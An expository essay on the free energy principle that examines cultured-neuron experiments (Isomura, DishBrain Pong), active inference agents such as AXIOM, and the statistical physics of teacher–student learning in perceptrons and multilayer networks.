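Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In the simplest version of this rule, the change in W is proportional to the average of x·o. Since x and o are never negative, synapses can only grow. Isomura and colleagues say that naive Hebbian rules cannot solve even simple versions of this task, citing their earlier theoretical work, but they did not fit such a rule or any other rival to the recordings.

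The learning rule in their model is a Hebbian rule with an added term that weakens synapses from silent inputs while the neuron is active. A Hebbian rule with this correction would therefore have predicted the same results. Models of competitive learning, in which neurons come to specialise in different inputs, have used close relatives of this rule since the 1970s. The 2015 study attributed the cultures' learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity and called the results consistent with the free energy principle. Both descriptions can be true because they are two ways of writing the same equations.

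The Bayesian description adds a reason for choosing this particular correction. If h did not depend on the synapses, lowering L would give the plain Hebbian rule. The correction appears because h has to fall as the synapses strengthen if their strengths are to represent probabilities. A statistician who fitted a model of hidden sources to the pulses could derive the best balance between the two terms without any argument about Markov blankets or steady states, although Isomura and colleagues call the free energy principle necessary for determining it.

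A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that neuronal cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. That may be right, but the study's evidence supports a learning rule that can be interpreted as Bayesian. Showing that the interpretation helps would require comparing its predictions with those of Hebbian rules that have other kinds of correction.

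### Training neurons with predictable pulses

The cultures in Isomura's experiments could not affect their input. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which the culture's firing does affect its input, through a game of Pong. The team grew cortical cells from mouse embryos, or human neurons derived from stem cells, on chips with about 26,000 electrodes. Eight of the electrodes delivered information about the ball. Which one pulsed indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the rate rose from 4 to 40 pulses per second as the ball approached. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer compared the firing in two "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.

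If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage, followed by a four-second pause. The ball then restarted in a random direction. The system gave the neurons no chemical reward. The team reasoned that if neurons act to minimise surprise, they should start to fire in ways that keep the ball in play, because this avoids the random pulses.

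Each session lasted 20 minutes. The team compared rally lengths in the first five minutes with those in the last fifteen, over 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. The controls were chips with no cells, a simulated paddle moved by random noise, and cultures that controlled the paddle but received no pulses. Only the cultures that received information about the game improved, and by the end they did better than all three controls. These cultures missed the first ball less often, and more of their rallies lasted longer than three hits. Chips with human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, showed no learning.

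The controls without cells were important because, in an earlier pilot, the system had sometimes recorded its own pulses as neural activity, which may have made empty chips appear to play well. The team then changed the software so that it ignored the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

Kagan and colleagues report the improvement mainly as test statistics. For the human cells, t = 10.44 over 138 sessions, which corresponds to an average gain of about 0.9 standard deviations of the within-session change. That is large relative to the noise, but it does not measure how well the cultures played. The p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ exaggerates the certainty because it was calculated as if the sessions were independent, although they came from only eleven cultures. The human cultures also began worse than the empty chips, which explains some of their gain but not their lead at the end. The learning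 did not last between sessions, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time.

A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. With the usual feedback, the cultures improved again (t = 7.48). In a "silent" condition, the team dropped the pulses after hits and replaced the random pulses after misses with a pause of the same length. In a "no feedback" condition, the ball simply bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss. Neither of these two groups improved significantly, although the silent group was playing better than the no-feedback group by the end.

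This shows that what happened after a hit or miss mattered, but not that its predictability did. The pulses after hits and misses also differed in voltage, rate and duration. High-frequency stimulation can strengthen recently active synapses, as Kagan and colleagues note, so the burst after a hit might have reinforced the firing that led to the hit. A better experiment would deliver the same number of pulses at the same voltage and rate after hits and misses, and vary only whether their pattern was fixed or random.

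The silent condition is a problem for the team's explanation, because four seconds of silence are easy to predict and a culture that minimised surprise might have no reason to avoid them. Kagan and colleagues answer that the ball then restarts in a random direction, which makes missing it less predictable than playing on. They also used the entropy (unpredictability) of the neurons' firing as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses. But it also rose after silence, and ended higher than after random pulses. They call their results supportive but not conclusive.

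### "Sentience" and the comparison with reinforcement learning

The paper's title caused much of the controversy. Thirty researchers signed a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists. The signatories objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons can organise its activity to display intelligent and sentient behaviour. A blogger on The NESS (2022) questioned whether the cultures were playing Pong, since Pong is only one of probably hundreds of ways to represent the same inputs and outputs. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre liked the work but found the results unsurprising and described them as simple circuit responses.

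Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. Their original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They said their use of "intelligence" also agreed with many of the published definitions, of which there are at least 71. They acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

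The reply clarifies what they meant, but a thermostat that adjusts its own settings would arguably be sentient by this definition too. Uppsala's Ethics Blog makes the related point that only a specialist would recognise the technical meaning. The dispute over the word does not affect the measured improvement, but it does affect the claim to novelty, because Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Steve Potter had already used electrical stimulation to shape a cultured network's behaviour in a goal-directed learning task in 2008.

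Later studies compared DishBrain with deep reinforcement learning, which uses artificial neural networks. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024) limited the algorithms to roughly as many samples as a culture receives in real time. It presented the game to them in three formats, in case the input format gave one side an advantage. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) continued the comparison, again with mouse and human cells. Both studies used the DishBrain system, so they extend the original experiment but don't independently replicate it.

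Limiting the samples is fair when measuring how much a system learns from 20 minutes of play. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs far more experience, so a test with this limit does not show how well it can eventually play. But even a clear win for the neurons would not support the free energy principle, since neurons might learn quickly for many reasons. A more relevant test would be to fit an active inference model and a reward-learning model to the same culture and check which better predicts the culture's next paddle movements.

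### What each experiment could have refuted

Isomura's forecast tested a particular model of neurons and synapses. If it had failed, the group could have kept the free energy principle and looked for a different generative model, which the complete class theorem suggests they would have found. The experiment was valuable because the model predicted specifically how each synapse should change, and the recordings could have contradicted it.

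The Pong experiment came closer to testing the principle itself, because its prediction followed from the general claim that self-organising systems avoid surprise and did not require a specific generative model for the culture. But this looser prediction was also easier to defend against contrary results. If the cultures had failed to learn, Kagan's team could have blamed the coarse stimulation, and when silence had an unexpected effect, they could reinterpret it as a source of uncertainty. The principle deserves some credit for the design, because it led the team to try training neurons with predictable pulses after hits and unpredictable ones after misses. The cultures did learn, though it remains open whether predictability was the reason.

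## Artificial agents built on active inference

An engineer who builds an artificial agent writes its model, so a program can calculate every quantity in the theory. The researchers who trained cultured neurons to play Pong had to guess what model of the game, if any, the cells had. An artificial agent perceives and learns by minimizing variational free energy, but planning needs another quantity because the observations a plan would produce haven't happened yet.

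### A choice between two levers

Active inference agents choose the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = E[log q(z|π) − log p̃(x, z)]

As before, x is an observation and z its hidden causes. E is an average over the futures the agent predicts if it follows the plan π, and q(z|π) is its prediction of the hidden causes. The generative model p̃ encodes the agent's goals because it is biased to give preferred observations a high probability. If the agent should stay warm, for example, p̃ gives warmth a high probability.

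Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that if the agent's inferences are accurate, G splits into two parts:

G(π) = −E[log p̃(x)] − E[D(q(z|x)‖q(z|π))]

The first part is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, or how far the agent expects the observations to shift its beliefs about their hidden causes.

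Suppose a familiar lever gives food 60% of the time. A new lever is equally likely to be a good one, which gives food 90% of the time, or a bad one, which gives it 10% of the time, so the overall chance of food is 50%. The agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to food and 0.1 to no food. The first part of G is then 0.98 for the familiar lever and 1.20 for the new one. The agent learns nothing from pulling the familiar lever. One pull of the new lever moves its belief that the lever is good from 50% to either 90% or 10%, an information gain of 0.37 in both cases. Subtracting the information gain leaves G at 0.98 for the familiar lever and 0.84 for the new one, so the agent tries the new lever even though it is less likely to give food. If the agent's preferences instead assign 0.99 to food, G is 1.85 for the familiar lever and 1.94 for the new one, and the agent chooses the familiar lever.

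A reinforcement learner whose reward is log p̃(x) plus a bonus equal to the information gain would make the same choices as an active inference agent. Researchers had already proposed such bonuses, usually as ad hoc additions. Active inference is attractive because the bonus is supposed to follow from the theory.

### Does the bonus follow from free energy?

The usual argument is that a system that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues object that more than one quantity could count as future free energy. The most direct extension of variational free energy, which they call the free energy of the future, replaces q(z|π) in the definition of G with q(z|x), the belief after the observation. Like variational free energy, it is an upper bound on surprise, in this case the surprise expected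 relative to the agent's preferences. G equals this quantity minus the information gain, so on their account G favours exploration because it is defined that way.

They add that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, since one can write it with the information gain as a penalty. That seems a little too strong. In the lever example, where the preferences apply directly to food, the penalty cancels out and the agent is merely indifferent to information. They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the predicted future diverges from the desired one. It keeps the information gain but also favours outcomes that stay unpredictable even when their causes are known. On the two levers, with the original preferences, the candidates disagree:

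| Quantity to minimise | Familiar lever | New lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.98 | 0.84 | New |
| Free energy of the future | 0.98 | 1.20 | Familiar |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.31 | 0.51 | Familiar |

Later work has not settled how to justify expected free energy (G). *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) considers two settings. In the first, the definition of G yields all its published formulations, but nobody had justified that definition, and only a limited class of preferences is compatible with the agent's model of how causes produce observations. In the second, a justification exists but covers only two of the formulations. The journal version also discusses a proposed unification, based on the free energy principle, that applies only to systems without random fluctuations. By contrast, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de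 Vries, 2026) presents planning by expected free energy as a case of minimising variational free energy. The paper makes an engineering case for building robots this way and acknowledges that it offers no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

An agent could still work well without the derivation, in the way that many useful algorithms do.

### AXIOM and its ten games

*AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without a neural network. The agent comes from VERSES, a company where Friston also works.

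AXIOM consists of four mixture models, which sort data into clusters with similar properties. The first groups pixels of similar colour and position into objects. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one red ball applies to the next. The third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, each a linear rule for where an object will be in the next frame. The fourth predicts an object's next motion and the reward from the object's type, position and velocity, the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

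The models grow during play. When new data arrive, the program calculates their probability under each existing cluster, and adds a cluster if the highest is below a threshold. At first, many clusters in the last model record single events, such as losing a point when the ball left the screen at one spot. Every 500 frames, the program tries merging similar clusters, and keeps a merger if it doesn't worsen the model's predictions of reward and motion. After several mergers, the model predicts a lost point wherever the ball reaches the bottom.

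To choose a move, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of 32 actions and scores each by its predicted reward plus 0.1 times its expected information gain. The team chose the 0.1 weight, which is not in the formula for G. In practice, the planner is therefore a reinforcement learner with an exploration bonus.

The team also designed the games, with help from a language model. They feature single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and occasionally interact, and a player gains or loses one point at a time. Bounce is a version of Pong, and Cross is a version of Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. The team compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data: BBF, which learns the value of actions without modelling the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game. Each played for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average total reward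 over ten runs, with two ablations (versions of AXIOM with one part removed) on the right:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
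| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |
| Average of the ten | 71 | 2 | 2 | 37 | 85 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and trailed both rivals in Cross and Drive. The paper's text says it did at least as well in every game, but the paper's table contradicts this. The leads in Gold and Hunt are very large, while the lead over DreamerV3 in Impact is well within the variation between runs. The rivals improve with more experience, so the result is about speed of learning.

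AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters after training, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning adds another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step for AXIOM, and BBF doesn't plan. Heins and colleagues report a total of about 30 minutes per game for both AXIOM and BBF, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3, on one A100 graphics processor. Their per-step times imply roughly 45 to 90 minutes for AXIOM.

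All these figures come from VERSES's own tests on games its team built to suit the question. The company has published the code for the agent and the games, so outsiders can check the results.

### How much comes from assumptions about objects?

The last column of the table, which shows AXIOM without the information gain, is the least favourable to active inference. This version had a higher average score than the full agent in eight of the ten games, and it beat both rivals in every game except Bounce. Several of the differences between the two versions are small relative to the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. The team explains that the information gain draws the agent towards situations where it learns more but loses points. Total reward over 10,000 steps includes every point lost while exploring, so the information gain might help in longer games or in games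 where rewards are harder to find. In these ten games, though, it mostly did not help, even though it is the term that distinguishes expected free energy from plain reward-seeking.

Merging clusters mattered much more. Without it, the average fell from 71 to 37, with most of the loss in Gold and Hunt, where the agent has to generalise across space. When the team fixed by hand the distance at which objects count as interacting, instead of letting the agent learn it, the average rose to 94, a larger gain than from removing the agent's curiosity.

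No ablation removes the object model itself, so the paper's results don't show how much of the lead over BBF and DreamerV3 comes from it. I suspect most of the lead does, because those two systems start from raw pixels and must learn to represent objects. Bayesian learning of the model may also contribute a good share. Separating the two effects would require giving DreamerV3 the same list of objects, positions and velocities, or training a neural network on that list and using it to plan for reward alone.

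This leads to an older objection, the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the problem of how a reasoning program can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. Philosophers broadened it to ask how an agent knows which facts are relevant. Expected free energy does not solve this broader problem. The agent at the levers can weigh food against information only because somebody has already given it two hypotheses and two outcomes, and nothing in G would lead it to consider whether something else, such as the time of day, matters.

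AXIOM offers a partial answer, since it sets its own number of objects, types and motions. But it can't invent a new kind of property. If touching a key on one side of the screen opened a door on the other, AXIOM would struggle, because its model relates each object only to the nearest one within a set distance. When the team recoloured the objects halfway through a game, the agent treated them as new types and had to relearn how they move, unless the team had it identify them by shape. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the core assumptions and that future agents should learn them from data.

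The frame problem also affects other approaches. Deep learning avoids some hand-written assumptions by learning its own features, but it needs much more data. Combining expected free energy with deep networks is therefore a natural step, and several groups have tried it.

### A deep agent that kept pressing "down"

Champion, Grześ and colleagues, in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built an active inference agent one network at a time. An encoder turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, and a decoder turns a state back into an image. A transition network predicts the next state from the current one and an action, and a critic scores the actions. One version of the agent maximised reward. The other minimised expected free energy, which differed from the reward objective only by including an information term. On a task based on dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes,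 the reward version learned to solve the task, while the expected free energy version almost always chose the same action.

The cause was how the agent calculated the information term, which compared the transition network's prediction with the encoder's belief after the next image arrived. In the definition of G, a large difference between the two counts in an action's favour because the agent has learned something. This agent's term instead pushed the two together, which is easiest to achieve by repeating one action until its effects are perfectly predictable. Moving down brought an average reward of zero and every other action brought a negative average, so the agent settled on moving down.

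Critics of the free energy principle have long argued that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The standard reply is that expected free energy includes a term that rewards curiosity. In this case, that term produced behavior close to sitting in the dark room. Champion and colleagues also found in simulations that the term can make an agent lose information, and they consider the right formulation for deep networks an open question.

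The agent was minimising a faulty approximation to expected free energy, so its failure doesn't refute expected free energy as defined. An earlier agent by Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues did solve the dSprites task by combining expected free energy with a tree search over future actions, although Champion's team questions two independence assumptions in its calculation. AXIOM avoids the problem because its clusters keep simple counts, so the program can calculate information gain directly from them. Large neural networks don't allow this direct calculation, so their designers have to choose an approximation and cannot yet use the theory to decide which.

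### Deriving a network from the principle

Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, work in the other direction. They start from the principle and derive a type of network that already existed. An attractor network settles into one of several stable patterns of activity, as Hopfield's memory network does. Spisak and Friston treat each unit as a small system with its own Markov blanket and a state σ between −1 and 1. The probability of a pattern of activity is then proportional to

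exp(Σ bᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

Here bᵢ is the bias of unit i towards being on, and Jᵢⱼ is the symmetric part of the coupling between units i and j. This is the Gibbs distribution of a Hopfield network with continuous states. Minimising variational free energy with respect to a unit's state gives a rule for updating its activity, and minimising it with respect to the couplings gives a learning rule that tends to make the stored patterns nearly orthogonal. Spisak and Friston report simulations in which the networks generalise to new inputs, learn sequences and resist forgetting.

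The word "emerging" in the title needs some qualification. The Hopfield form comes from how they defined the units: each state has a particular probability distribution, couplings multiply a neighbour's state by a weight, and inputs add to the bias. They acknowledge that this part of the derivation doesn't use free energy minimisation. The free energy principle contributes the rules for activity and learning. The preference for orthogonal patterns is the more interesting result because they didn't put it in by hand.

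### Are language models active inference agents?

Language models were not designed with active inference in mind, so the theory can only describe them. Their initial training minimises −log p(x) for each next token, which is surprise by definition, so saying that the training minimises surprise adds nothing. The disagreement over applying the theory to language models is about action.

*Predictive Minds* (2023), by Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov, argues that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. The paper expects this loop to close, for instance as models' output enters later training data. A model might then reduce its prediction error by changing the world to match its predictions. *Generating Meaning* (2024), by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and colleagues, gives more weight to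 the missing loop, arguing that living things ground their understanding by acting and seeing what happens, whereas generative models learn passively from data.

Both papers are conceptual arguments, and the systems they describe have since changed. A language model with tools can run a program, read the output and try again, which is a loop between action and perception. However, the weights usually stay fixed while the loop runs, and the extra training that such agents receive typically rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction.

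A quantitative test now seems feasible. Suppose a model is looking for a bug and can run one of several checks before it proposes a fix. Researchers could estimate the probability it assigns to each possible fault before and after each check, calculate the expected information gain, and predict which check it will run. They would need to infer its preferences from separate choices in which there is nothing to learn, because otherwise they could adjust the preferences to explain almost any behaviour. The size of the exploration bonus would distinguish active inference from ordinary curiosity, because expected free energy fixes the weight of information gain at one relative to log p̃(x), while an ordinary curiosity bonus can have any weight.

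## A student network that learns from a teacher network

In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida introduced the founding problem of the statistical mechanics of learning, which uses networks far simpler than language models. One network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network of the same design, the student, has to reproduce the labels without access to the teacher's weights. Since the theorist chooses the teacher, they know the correct label for every possible input and can calculate how well the student generalises instead of estimating it from a test set.

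The simplest case is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Suppose every weight is also either +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible students. The theory describes a student picked at random from all those that agree with the teacher on every training example. It doesn't follow a training run. If all students were equally likely beforehand, the random pick is a draw from the Bayesian posterior.

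### Counting the students that survive

The order parameter is the overlap between the student's weights w and the teacher's weights t:

R = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w_N t_N)/N

The student and teacher disagree on a fraction (1 − R)/2 of their weights, so they are identical when the overlap R is 1 and agree on half their weights when it is 0. The overlap also determines the student's error on new inputs. Each perceptron divides the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, and the angle between the two boundaries is arccos(R). The student is wrong about inputs that fall between the boundaries, so for random inputs and large N its error is arccos(R)/π.

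Let α be the number of training examples per weight. The number of students with overlap R is roughly exp(N·H), where H is the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) for p = (1 − R)/2. Each of them gets a random example right with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and has to get all αN examples right to survive. The expected number of survivors is therefore about exp(N·S), with

S(R) = H((1 − R)/2) + α log(1 − arccos(R)/π)

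| Overlap R | Error | H | S at α = 1 | S at α = 1.3 | S at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | −0.208 | −0.347 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.562 | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.423 | 0.131 | 0.043 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.199 | 0.044 | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.031 | −0.015 | −0.028 | −0.038 |
| 1 (the teacher) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the formula gives about e^131 surviving students at an overlap of 0.7. With 1,500 examples it gives about e^−15, which is less than one millionth. Once α exceeds about 1.45, S is negative for every R below 1, and only the teacher is left. The last other students to be ruled out have an overlap of about 0.7, so on this calculation the error jumps from about 25% to zero.

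The teacher corresponds to the lone state in the earlier free energy example, and the imperfect students correspond to the large group. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* makes this parallel exact for very noisy training, where the free energy per weight is α·arccos(R)/π − T·H. In this case too, the student jumps suddenly to perfect generalisation.

### From the average dataset to the typical one

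The calculation so far averages the number of survivors over all possible training sets, which physicists call an annealed average. This average can be far larger than the number a typical training set leaves. If one training set in a thousand left a billion students and the rest left only the teacher, the average would be about a million, but a typical training set would still leave only the teacher. Similarly, with 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the expected number of survivors at an overlap of 0.7 is about e^43, but a typical training set leaves none.

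The annealed threshold is still a useful upper limit, because survivors must be rare if their expected number is close to zero. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, develops rigorous bounds from similar ideas. In many cases these bounds are much tighter than those of Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, the standard worst-case approach, and they can show phase transitions.

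To describe a typical training set, one has to average log Z, where Z is the number of survivors, instead of taking the logarithm of the average. Rare training sets with huge values of Z then count for much less. But the logarithm makes the average hard to calculate, so physicists use the replica method, which starts from an identity:

average of log Z = limit, as m → 0, of (average of Z^m − 1)/m

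When m is a whole number, Z^m counts the ways to choose m students, or replicas, that all fit the same data. Averaging over the data leaves an expression that depends only on the replicas' overlaps with one another and with the teacher. In a very large network, one set of overlaps accounts for almost all of this average. Physicists then usually assume that the replicas are interchangeable, find the dominant overlaps and extend the formula from whole numbers to m near zero. This extension is not guaranteed to be valid in general.

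Assuming that the replicas are interchangeable is safe in this problem because, given only the data, any surviving student could equally well have been the teacher. Two random survivors therefore overlap with each other as much as each overlaps with the teacher. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, explain that this symmetry makes the simplest form of the replica calculation correct.

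In 1990, Géza Györgyi and, separately, Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung used the replica method to predict a jump to perfect generalisation at about 1.245 examples per weight. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) set out the broader theory and compared the replica results with the annealed average and the limit of very noisy training.

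A proof took much longer. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, showed that under some technical conditions the replica formula is correct for a broad class of one-layer models, including this perceptron. The formula for (log Z)/N, with Z now the fraction of students that survive, is

maximum over q of the minimum over r of [ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2]

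The number q is the overlap. The function ψ(r) comes from guessing a single weight from a noisy measurement of strength r, and Ψ(q) comes from guessing a single label with partial knowledge of the teacher. A calculation over 2^N students thus reduces to two small guessing problems that must be consistent with each other. The proof gradually transforms the original problem into these two and tracks the change in free energy.

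Barbier and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 1.249 numerically from the proven formula, without rigorous bounds on the numerical error. The equivalent problem without a teacher, which asks how many random labels a binary perceptron can store, is harder. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard conjectured in 1989 that the answer is about 0.833 per weight. Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, proved that the capacity is no higher than this, assuming that a certain function of two variables has its maximum where it appears to. Jian Ding and Nike Sun had earlier proved, under a similar condition, that the capacity is no lower.

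### Enough data, but no fast way to learn

Above 1.249 examples per weight, the data are enough to identify the teacher. Testing every possible student would find it, but with 1,000 weights there are about 10^301 students, too many to test. Barbier and colleagues found that a fast algorithm called generalised approximate message passing (GAMP) reaches perfect generalisation only above about 1.493 examples per weight. GAMP keeps an estimate of every weight and of its uncertainty, and repeatedly revises both to fit the labels better.

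The replica formula explains why. In a large network, GAMP's overlap with the teacher follows a simple recursion, whose fixed points are the stationary points of the formula. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the formula has its highest maximum at q = 1, where the student matches the teacher, and a lower maximum at a smaller overlap. GAMP starts with an overlap near zero, climbs to the lower maximum and stays there. Physicists call such a state metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

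The table of survivors helps explain why the teacher is so hard to find. At an overlap of 0.99, S is negative even at α = 1, so a typical training set leaves no students that close to the teacher. A student with 1,000 weights that differs from the teacher in one of them gets 2% of inputs wrong, or about 26 of 1,300 training examples. Students with overlaps around 0.7 are far more numerous, and some of them make no more mistakes than that on the training set, so a low training error is weak evidence that a student is close to the teacher. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the typical solutions as isolated from one another at every α, and the teacher as distinguishable from the others only by its error on new inputs.

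Nobody has proved that a better algorithm is impossible, though Barbier and colleagues tended to conjecture that no efficient one exists in the gap. Loureiro (2026) reports in *A Statistical Physics Perspective On the theory of Machine Learning* that mathematicians have shown message passing to be optimal among first-order methods, which include gradient descent. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) compares a teacher in such a hard region with a one-way function in cryptography, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Labelling inputs with a known perceptron takes almost no time, but recovering the perceptron from the labels may take exponentially long.

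The size of the gap depends on the teacher. If the weights can take continuous values and some are zero, the optimal error falls smoothly as data accumulate, and GAMP reaches that optimum at every α. Another teacher is a binary perceptron that outputs +1 when its weighted sum is far enough from zero in either direction, with the cut-off set so that both labels are equally common. For this teacher, one example per weight is enough in principle, but GAMP needs 1.566. No method could need fewer than one, because each label carries one bit and each weight needs one. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule, and it learned only an approximation, even with considerably more data.

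### A student with many neurons

A perceptron has only one neuron, so it can't show how the parts of a network come to do different jobs. Physicists had studied networks with a handful of hidden neurons since the 1990s, as well as networks so wide that their internal representations hardly change. Until recently, they had not found a general way to analyze nonlinear networks whose width grows in proportion to their input size and that are trained on about as many examples as they have weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), published in *Physical Review X* in 2026, offers one.

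In their set-up, the teacher and student are multilayer perceptrons with d inputs and a number of hidden neurons proportional to d. The inputs and the teacher's weights are random, and the output is a number with noise added. The student is given the teacher's architecture, the noise level and the distributions that generated the weights, but not the weights. A network of this shape has on the order of d² weights, so α now stands for the number of examples divided by d². For instance, with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the hidden layer has 20,000 weights, and α = 3 means 120,000 examples.

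The theory for one hidden layer splits the teacher's output into a linear part, a quadratic part and a higher-order remainder. The linear part has only d unknown coefficients, so the student learns it perfectly. The quadratic part has about d²/2, and the student can learn it gradually. The third-order part has far more coefficients than there are examples, so the student can learn it only by identifying the individual neurons that produce it. Until then, the higher-order parts act like extra noise.

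This leads to two phases. With little data, the student fits the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without reproducing any of its neurons. Beyond a critical α, individual hidden neurons in the student start to align with individual neurons in the teacher, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. Neurons with a strong influence on the output specialise first. If all the neurons have equal influence, they specialise together, and if their influence varies continuously, they specialise through an endless sequence of small transitions. With tanh neurons, the error stays flat until specialisation begins and then drops suddenly, because the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, has no quadratic part.

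Because a single overlap can't describe all this, the team uses one order parameter for how well the student matches the teacher's quadratic part, and a separate overlap for each group of neurons with the same influence on the output. The quadratic part is a large matrix, and standard replica calculations can't count how many weight settings produce a given match. The team therefore replaces the matrix's true distribution with a simpler one that has the same second moment, and then uses results from random matrix theory.

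In a student with two hidden layers, the layers can specialise at different amounts of data, and the one nearer the input specialises first. The student can also learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either one. For three or more hidden layers, the team had to use activation functions with no linear or quadratic part, which rules out the standard ones. In these deeper networks, the theory predicts that all the layers begin to specialise at once.

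### What the simulations reached

To test the predictions, the team sampled student networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a moving particle whose momentum is periodically randomised. For networks with one hidden layer, they used 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons and averaged over 12 random teachers and training sets. The measured errors and overlaps closely followed the theoretical curves for specialised students, with the overlaps rising group by group in the predicted order. This match is good evidence for the formulas. However, because the runs started from the teacher's own weights, they show that specialised solutions exist and have the predicted error, but not that a student could find them.

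When the student started from random weights instead, and the neurons' influence on the output took only a few distinct values, the error fell quickly to the level predicted for an unspecialised student and stayed there for a long time. The time to escape this plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs would roughly square it. ADAM, a popular version of gradient descent, also took exponentially long to specialise. When the hidden weights were binary, the sampler never specialised unless it started from the teacher. When the neurons' influence varied continuously, the tests were inconclusive.

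The plateau is better evidence for the theory than the runs that started from the teacher's weights. The equations predict its height without being fitted to the training runs, and several quite different algorithms stopped there when they could have stopped elsewhere. A message-passing algorithm designed for the quadratic part reached the same error as the unspecialised solution, as the theory predicts for the limit of large d.

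The formulas are not proven in general. The team conjectures that they are exact for some types of neuron, with a partial proof for one hidden layer, but is less sure where they depend on the random matrix calculation. In one check, the team compared the formulas with a rigorous result for networks whose neurons square their input. If the hidden layer is narrower than the input, the formulas seem to predict specialisation where the rigorous result rules it out. The predicted free energy is never off by more than about 1%, so numerical error might be the cause, but the example shows that a nearly correct free energy can still give the wrong phase.

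### Random inputs, known teachers and real training

The assumption of random inputs is the easiest to relax. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, and Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to correlated inputs. They report that it also works with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The extended theory still requires the outputs to come from a teacher of known form.

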